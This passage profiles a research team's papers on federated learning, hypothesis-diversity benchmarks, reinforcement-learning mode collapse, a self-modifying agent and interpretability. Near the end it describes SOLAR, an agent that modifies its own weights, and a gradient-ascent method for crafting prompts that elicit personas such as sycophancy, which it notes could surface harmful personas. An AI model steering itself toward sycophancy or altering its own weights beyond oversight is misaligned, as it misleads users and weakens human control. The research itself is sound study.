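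This works if similar patients have similar outcomes everywhere. It does not help in the earlier example, where two hospitals gave the same drug to different kinds of patient. The same record implies a different risk at each hospital, and changing how often the record counts does not change that.

Much of the work was preparing the data. In eICU, the American intensive care database Liu had used in Boston, more than 40% of the drug names were missing, and hospitals recorded the same drug under different names. The team filled in some of the missing names and merged the synonyms, which cut the missing share to about 20% and raised the overlap between hospitals from almost nothing to more than 90%.

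The team predicted deaths, ventilator use, sepsis and length of stay at five target hospitals. FedWeight generally did better than ordinary federated learning, and its results came close to those of a model trained on pooled records. Its advantage over FedProx, an established method that penalises local models for moving too far from the shared one, was less clear. FedWeight predicted deaths better than FedProx at three hospitals and worse at two. When the team trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-III, a separate intensive care database, FedProx had slightly better average results for deaths, sepsis and length of stay, although FedWeight's results varied less. The abstract's claim that FedWeight consistently outperforms standard methods is therefore too strong.

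The significance tests also need to be interpreted with caution because they compare scores on random redraws of the same test patients. With enough redraws, even a tiny difference looks significant.

Zhu and colleagues also examined which inputs mattered most. For predicting death, these included drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure and high levels of lactate and urea in the blood, all known signs of severe illness. For predicting ventilator use, the most important drug was propofol, a sedative that doctors often give to patients already on a ventilator. About two thirds of the patients in eICU went on a ventilator more than once, so the researchers suggest that the model may partly have recognised earlier ventilation instead of predicting a new need for it. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a 2026 systematic review, lists FedWeight among proposed remedies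 for differences between hospitals.

### A codebook that grows

The preprint with Tianyi Zhang and Yu Cao of the University of Minnesota, listed on the biomedical informatics page as an ICML 2025 paper, combines Liu's Boston and Mila work. It addresses the problem of data that differ between sites. *LoAdaBoost* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2020), from Liu's time in Boston and with Liu as last author, had trained models on intensive care data with such differences. The preprint's network replaces segments of its vectors with entries from a codebook, as in Liu's Mila paper on discrete communication, which the preprint cites as an inspiration.

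A single codebook may suit some sites badly, so Zhang and colleagues let it grow. All sites begin with the same small codebook of 32 or 64 entries and train the network together. Each site then runs the trained network 20 times with dropout switched on and calculates the entropy of the resulting predictions:

e = −Σ p log p

Here p is the predicted probability of each possible label. The entropy is zero when the network gives one label a probability of 1, and it rises as the probability spreads over more labels. A site receives new codebook entries if its entropy exceeds the lowest value at any site by more than a set margin. With a margin of 10% and entropies of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.35, the limit is 0.22, so only the third site gets more entries. The program places the new entries at the centres of clusters in that site's vectors. They stay with the site and do not enter the average, so a site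 with unusual data has some entries of its own. One to three extensions are usually enough.

The experiments used ordinary pictures, not medical data. The main test had nine sites, three with upright pictures, three with pictures turned by 50 degrees and three with pictures turned by 120 degrees in the opposite direction. The team compared the method with ordinary federated learning and with DisTrans, which transforms the data at each site to reduce the differences between sites.

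| Pictures | Ordinary federated learning | DisTrans | Growing codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 78.0% | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 80.3% | 70.7% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 66.0% | 89.8% | 94.2% |
| Objects, 10 kinds (CIFAR-10) | 61.7% | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| Objects, 100 kinds (CIFAR-100) | 8.8% | 26.7% | 32.6% |

The abstract gives accuracy gains of 3% to 22.1%. These are relative gains over DisTrans, and the largest, on CIFAR-100, is about six percentage points. Growing the codebook seems to matter. On the same pictures, a codebook that started at its final size reached only 13% accuracy, compared with 34% for one that grew to that size. The method was less successful when sites differed in their mix of labels rather than the appearance of their pictures. In that test on CIFAR-10, it scored 62.7%, compared with 64.6% for an earlier method,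 FedBR.

Zhang and colleagues present the 39% to 96% fall in uncertainty as a second benefit, but this is doubtful. On CIFAR-10 the average entropy fell to 0.022, equivalent to giving one label a probability of more than 99%, yet the network was wrong about 28% of the pictures. A well-calibrated network would have been much less certain. Entropy may still be useful for finding the sites that need more entries, but it would mislead a doctor who used it to decide when to trust such a model.

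### The Safe Generative AI workshop

Overconfidence was also one of the topics of the Safe Generative AI workshop, which Liu helped organise at NeurIPS, one of the main annual machine learning conferences. The workshop took place at the Vancouver Convention Center on December 15, 2024. NeurIPS workshops are one-day meetings on a single subject, and organisers compete for a place. Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* that the conference had accepted 56 of 204 proposals.

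The *Safe Generative AI* workshop at NeurIPS lists eight organisers: Liu, Ling Pan, Tailin Wu, Bonaventure Dossou, Emmanuel Bengio, Yilun Du, Dinghuai Zhang and Yoshua Bengio. Liu had already published with Dossou, Zhang and Yoshua Bengio while at Mila.

Their joint statement on the Safe Generative AI Workshop (2024) website begins with the view of many researchers that advanced AI "could potentially put human society at risk", especially if it becomes smarter than humans. It then turns to generative models, which produce text, images or other content, and to their use in research, science and business. The organisers named seven concerns:

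- harmful or biased content
- attacks with inputs designed to make a model fail
- privacy and security
- bias and unfairness
- the ethics of using generative AI
- poor performance on data unlike the training data
- overconfidence in the reliability of what a model generates

The Safe Generative AI Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2024) also lists reliability, evaluation methods, and safe exploration, for example in scientific discovery. Safe exploration is the closest to the aims of Liu's team, since a system that chooses its own experiments needs limits on what it may try. Liu had already researched overconfidence and performance on unfamiliar data. None of the ten topics is specifically about losing control of systems smarter than humans, the danger with which the statement begins, although the list was open to other subjects.

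The organisers asked for papers of four to eight pages, which reviewers would judge without knowing who wrote them. The workshop did not publish accepted papers in formal proceedings, so researchers could present unfinished work and still submit it to a conference later. Researchers presented their papers as posters, with short talks for a selection, and the organisers offered up to three best-paper prizes.

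The organisers justified the workshop partly by claiming that no other workshop had focused on this topic in the previous two years, which is hard to defend if taken literally. In June 2024 the computer vision conference CVPR hosted a workshop on responsible generative AI, whose papers, in CVF's *ReGenAI* (2024), include one on reducing bias in image generators. A workshop at ICML (2024) on July 26 covered safeguards for the next generation of AI systems, including content moderation and training methods.

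NeurIPS 2024 had other workshops on the subject. One dealt with red teaming, the practice of attacking a generative model to find its weaknesses. Another, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), met the day before Liu's and covered the safety, alignment, governance and ethics of language models. It also planned a panel on whether researchers should keep pursuing more capable, general-purpose models. A narrower version of the claim is easier to accept, because Liu and his colleagues covered every kind of generative model and gave unusual attention to scientific research.

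Eight people put their names to the joint statement, and it doesn't show which of its concerns Liu considers most serious. He has written little about safety under his own name. In August 2024, Liu (2024), in *[call for papers] Neurips safe generative AI workshop*, invited papers on safety in language models, models that also handle images, and reinforcement learning, including training on human feedback. The announcement is short and contains no argument about the risks. The commitment on the 2024 website appears to be the clearest statement of his team's position.

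In *NUS Artificial Scientific Intelligence Lab is recruiting*, a later notice for positions starting in 2026, Liu gave the renamed team's mission as "to push the limits of humankind for the greatest benefit to all". The mission still includes AI that conducts research autonomously but no longer mentions safety.

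## The Artificial Scientific Intelligence Team and AI that does research

In August 2025 the Department of Biomedical Informatics still listed Liu's team as CogAI4Sci. His notice for internships starting in early 2026 used the name Artificial Scientific Intelligence Lab, so the team was probably renamed in the months between. NUS kept the old name on its ophthalmology page for longer.

NUS lists three themes for the renamed team: AI that does research to improve AI itself ("autoresearch"), AI as an object of science, and AI that works with people on biomedical research. On July 31, 2026, Liu advertised places for one postdoctoral researcher, several doctoral students to start in 2027, and interns, visiting scholars and visiting clinicians (Liu, 2026, *Recruiting! Artificial Scientific Intelligence Lab at NUS is hiring*). The team also works with people outside Singapore, and several of its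 recent papers have first authors at institutions in India or the United States.

### Many explanations for the same data

A system that does research has to choose experiments and learn from the results. *Auto-Bench* (Chen, Anumasa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well large language models, the type of model behind chatbots, can do this. The model proposes a hypothesis, chooses an experiment, gets the result from a program that has the correct answer, and revises its hypothesis. Accuracy fell as the tasks required more steps.

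*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) later tested newer models on a similar task, finding causal links with a limited number of experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, compared with 42.7% for a standard statistical algorithm and 23.6% for random guessing. Deb and colleagues regard these results more as a check of their benchmark than as an evaluation of the models.

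Auto-Bench tests for a single right answer, but real data often fit several. Suppose that disturbing gene A changes genes B and C, and disturbing B changes only C. A may act on C only through B, or it may also act on C directly, and these experiments cannot distinguish the two possibilities. When several hypotheses fit the same observations, the problem is called underdetermination. A researcher who stops at the first hypothesis that fits may never plan the experiment that would rule it out.

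Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, measured how many of the fitting hypotheses a language model can find. The paper was a spotlight, a distinction for selected papers, at the ICML conference in 2026. It has three tasks:

- drawing networks of causes that fit the effects of disturbing single parts
- reconstructing stacks of blocks from a view from above
- writing logical expressions with operators such as AND, OR and NOT that relate the traits of two parents to a trait of their offspring

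In each task a program lists every valid answer in advance, so the scoring needs no human or AI judge.

Take a view from above that shows three occupied cells in a grid. Blocks cannot float, and each stack may be one, two or three blocks high. Each cell therefore has three possible heights, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid structures. The benchmark asks for as many answers as there are valid ones, here 27. Suppose that 24 of a model's answers fit the view but only 15 of these are different, and that the other three are wrong and all different. The model then gets three scores:

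- Validity, the share of answers that fit the observations: 24/27 = 89%
- Uniqueness, the share of answers that do not repeat an earlier one: 18/27 = 67%
- Recovery, the share of all valid hypotheses that the model found: 15/27 = 56%

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, all now well behind the best models. The table shows Recovery at the hardest of the three main levels, and its last column gives Validity for the logical expressions.

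| Model | Causal networks | Block structures | Logical expressions | Validity, logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 48.0% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 95.1% | 47.4% | 52.2% |
| Grok 4 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 36.5% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 36.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | 48.7% | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.0% | 66.6% |

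The best three models had almost no trouble with the first two tasks, so the team gave them larger problems. With 160 valid causal networks, every answer was still valid, but Recovery fell to 58–72%. With 125 valid block structures, it was 65–79%. A program that picked valid answers evenly at random, with no memory of earlier picks, would recover about 63% in both cases. The models should have done better than that, because the prompts include their earlier answers. Still, it looks more like the models lost track of a long list than like they kept repeating a few answers.

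Low Recovery can also have different causes. About two thirds of GPT-4o's logical expressions were valid, but it repeated them so often that it found only 14% of the set. Roughly 90% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's valid expressions were not repeats, and its Recovery was low mainly because nearly half of its answers were invalid. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that mode collapse, in which a model narrows to a few outputs, is only one of several failures here.

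The logical task also counts "x" and "x AND (x OR y)" as two hypotheses, although they are true in exactly the same cases. Two inputs allow 16 possible truth tables, and a single observation leaves eight of them. In one problem with a single observation, the benchmark lists 40 hypotheses, which therefore make at most eight different sets of predictions. Chen and colleagues treat expressions that make the same predictions as different mechanisms. A model that leaves out these equivalent expressions gets a lower Recovery score, even though more observations of this kind could not tell them apart from the ones it gave.

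Their explanation for narrow coverage is a simple bound. If K favourite hypotheses together have probability α, then N independent answers contain on average at most

K + N(1 − α)

different hypotheses. With five favourites that take up 99% of the probability, 100 answers yield at most six on average. More answers therefore help very little, and in the experiments, tripling their number or making the choice of words more random did not reliably raise Recovery. The team had some success by asking separately for hypotheses of each level of complexity. This raised Recovery for four models and lowered it for three, including a fall from 25.6% to 6.4% for DeepSeek-R1.

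Chen and colleagues also tested the models on real data from six yeast genes and report the same narrowing, but their results give this little support. GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every hypothesis, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 86%, and the other three models gave no valid answer.

### Mode collapse in reinforcement learning

Training may be one reason models return to the same answers. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, also an ICML paper, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that ordinary reinforcement learning produces mode collapse even when a model explores well.

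They consider a policy that gives every possible answer i a score zᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

Training tries to raise the average reward r̄ = Σ pₖrₖ. If it always moves the scores in the direction that raises r̄ fastest, each score changes at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The term in brackets compares the answer's reward with the average. The factor pᵢ appears because the policy learns about an answer only when it samples that answer, and it samples likely answers more often.

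Suppose two good answers have reward 1 and probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and bad answers with reward 0 have the remaining 0.4. The average reward is 0.6. The score of the first good answer rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and that of the second at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the gap between them widens although both are equally good. If the bad answers count as a single outcome, then by the time their probability has fallen to 2%, the two good answers have probabilities of 84% and 14%.

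Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable and the divergence exponential, which is too strong for equally good answers. As the average reward approaches 1, the term in brackets approaches zero and the likelier answer's lead grows more slowly. In this example, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities eventually grows only about as fast as the square root of training time. If all answers had the same reward, the probabilities would not change. Sinha and colleagues also state that the collapse does not depend on entropy regularization, a common bonus for spreading probability over many answers. But in this simple setting, the best policy under such a bonus gives equally good answers equal probabilities.

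Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the answer. This cancels the factor pᵢ, and the scores now change at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢR

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers, here 2. The first good answer's score rises at 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 and the second's at 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, so the rarer answer catches up. The bad answers lose ground, and the policy settles at 0.5 for each good answer. In general it settles at probabilities proportional to reward, which is also the aim of the GFlowNets Liu had worked with at Mila.

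A real model's probability of giving a whole answer is often hard to calculate, so the team estimates it by counting how often the answer appears among samples. They build on GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If one good answer appears 8 times in a group of 16 and another appears twice, their frequencies are 1/2 and 1/8. Dividing a reward of 1 by these frequencies gives 2 for each copy of the first answer and 8 for each copy of the second, so both answers contribute the same total, 16.

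The team trained Gemma 3, a small language model from Google, on the three HypoSpace tasks. Recovery was 44% for causal networks, compared with 16% for plain GRPO. For block structures it was 90% compared with 32%, and for logical expressions 61% compared with 10%. These are large gains, but the comparison leaves out Gemma before training, so it does not show how much GRPO had reduced diversity. The causal result is also the best from 15 combinations of group size and the lowest frequency allowed in the division. Recovery in the others ranged from 18% to 42%, still above plain GRPO.

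The method also did well at designing drug molecules, which the team scored by computer on binding to a coronavirus protein, ease of synthesis and other properties. It found 1,580 different molecules that scored above a strict threshold, while REINVENT, an established method, found 418.

Counting fails when there are too many possible outcomes. If every molecule in a group is different, each has the same frequency and the division changes nothing. Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026), in *MIPS*, addressed this in October 2026 for objects that a policy builds step by step. The policy can calculate the probability of the particular route it took, but many routes may lead to the same object. A second model therefore learns how likely each route is, given the finished object:

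P(object) = P(route) / P(route given object)

If the policy takes a certain route with probability 0.001, and that route accounts for 20% of the times the policy builds a particular molecule, the molecule's probability is 0.001 / 0.2, or 0.005. The estimate needs only one sample, but its accuracy depends on the second model.

Sandhu and colleagues drew 50,000 molecules from each trained policy. Plain GRPO repeated a single molecule, and the counting method averaged only 17 different ones. The new method produced 45,794 different molecules, while a GFlowNet designed for the task produced 34,744. It also found 70 distinct groups of high-scoring molecules, compared with 18 for the GFlowNet and none for GRPO or the counting method. This diversity lowers the mean predicted score to 4.47, which is similar to the GFlowNet's 4.19 but well below the 6.54 of GRPO's repeated molecule. The 70 groups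 matter more than the mean to a chemist who will test only the best candidates.

### SOLAR, an agent that changes its own weights

*SOLAR* (Vetcha and Liu, 2026) takes the autoresearch theme furthest. It describes an agent that decides how to modify its own weights for a new task. The university lists it as a main-conference paper at ACL 2026, a leading meeting on language technology, but the results below are from the version for an event at the AAAI conference in January 2026.

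The agent uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. SOLAR mostly works on an adapter, a set of extra weights about 1% of the model's size. First, a separate network reads 128 unlabelled questions of the new kind and generates a starting adapter. This network learned from saved adapters for seven sets of common-sense questions.

The language model then proposes a way to improve on this start, choosing from a list that Vetcha and Liu wrote by hand. It can continue training on the unlabelled questions, remix parts of the adapter, adjust the model's internal vectors, or combine predictions from several adapters. It also chooses settings, such as the number of training steps. A program applies the proposal and tests the modified model. A proposal earns a reward of 1 if accuracy improves and 0 otherwise, and the language model trains on its successful proposals.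 Vetcha and Liu ran two rounds of this, with 15 proposals sampled.

Vetcha and Liu plan three levels. The agent picks single changes from the list at the first level, combines them into chains at the second, and invents its own changes at the third. They ran only the first level, so "open-ended" in the title describes the plan more than the experiment. The outline of the third level includes a safety check before the agent applies an invented change, but no details of the check.

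On five sets of common-sense questions, SOLAR answered 59.5% correctly on average, compared with 49.0% for DnD, an earlier method that generates an adapter but does not modify it further. On five sets about mathematics, logic, social situations and code, SOLAR averaged 34.1%, compared with 26.8% for the best of the other methods. SOLAR scored highest on nine of the ten sets. The abstract also mentions medical reasoning, but the results table has no medical test.

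Some of the gain may have little to do with reasoning. One set consists of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about half right. SOLAR scored 58.8%, but the baseline that averages task-specific adapters scored only 14.7%. This suggests that many of the baseline's answers were in a form the scoring program could not use, and SOLAR may have improved partly by fixing that. The small model also had trouble writing proposals in the required format, so a larger Qwen model checked and corrected them. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose useful changes from a short list, but it did not test whether the model could find better ones than its designers.

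### Interpretability and contaminated medical data

Other papers fit the theme of AI as an object of science. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network's internal vectors represent. A network can store more concepts than its vectors have entries by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. In sparse dictionary learning, researchers try to separate the concepts by training a second network to rebuild the vectors from a larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. They hope each unit will then respond to one concept.

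Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that such a network can rebuild the vectors perfectly without finding the true concepts. The problem is again underdetermination, because many sets of units fit the same vectors. Training can also get stuck at a poor solution. In their example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for two concepts. One unit responds to both and always rebuilds (½, ½), while the other never responds. The squared error is ½ for each concept, yet no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it. Real dictionaries contain both units that mix several concepts and "dead" units that never respond.

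Tang and colleagues' remedy, feature anchoring, ties some of the units to directions that researchers already know. They report that it recovers substantially more of the true concepts in artificial data and improves results on real networks. They describe understanding models' internal mechanisms as essential for safe deployment. Their theory gives auditors reason for caution, because a low rebuilding error does not prove that the concepts found are the ones the model uses.

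*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) has the clearest link to safety. It describes control of a model's "personas" as critical for AI safety. A persona here is a pattern of behaviour, such as sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The team first identifies a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to the persona. Their two methods, RESGA and SAEGA, then start from a random prompt and adjust it step by step to bring the vectors closer to that direction, while keeping the text fluent. This produces a readable prompt with a known connection to the model's internals. The team reports that this works for sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for short-term reward in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The technique could presumably also help someone bring out a harmful persona.

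*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), a preprint from NUS, returns to the loss of diversity, this time in medical data. Hospitals increasingly use AI to write records, and later models may train on them. The researchers simulated this cycle and analysed more than 800,000 artificial data points, including clinical texts, reports on medical images, and the images themselves. With each generation, the output became more generic and lost the variety of real disease, while the models remained falsely confident in their diagnoses. Physicians who did not know where the texts came from judged the AI-written documentation clinically useless after two generations.

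The abstract presents this decline as a question of diagnostic reliability. The danger to patients is that an affected model can miss rare diseases without indicating any uncertainty. Generating more artificial data did not prevent the decline, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much more of the diversity.
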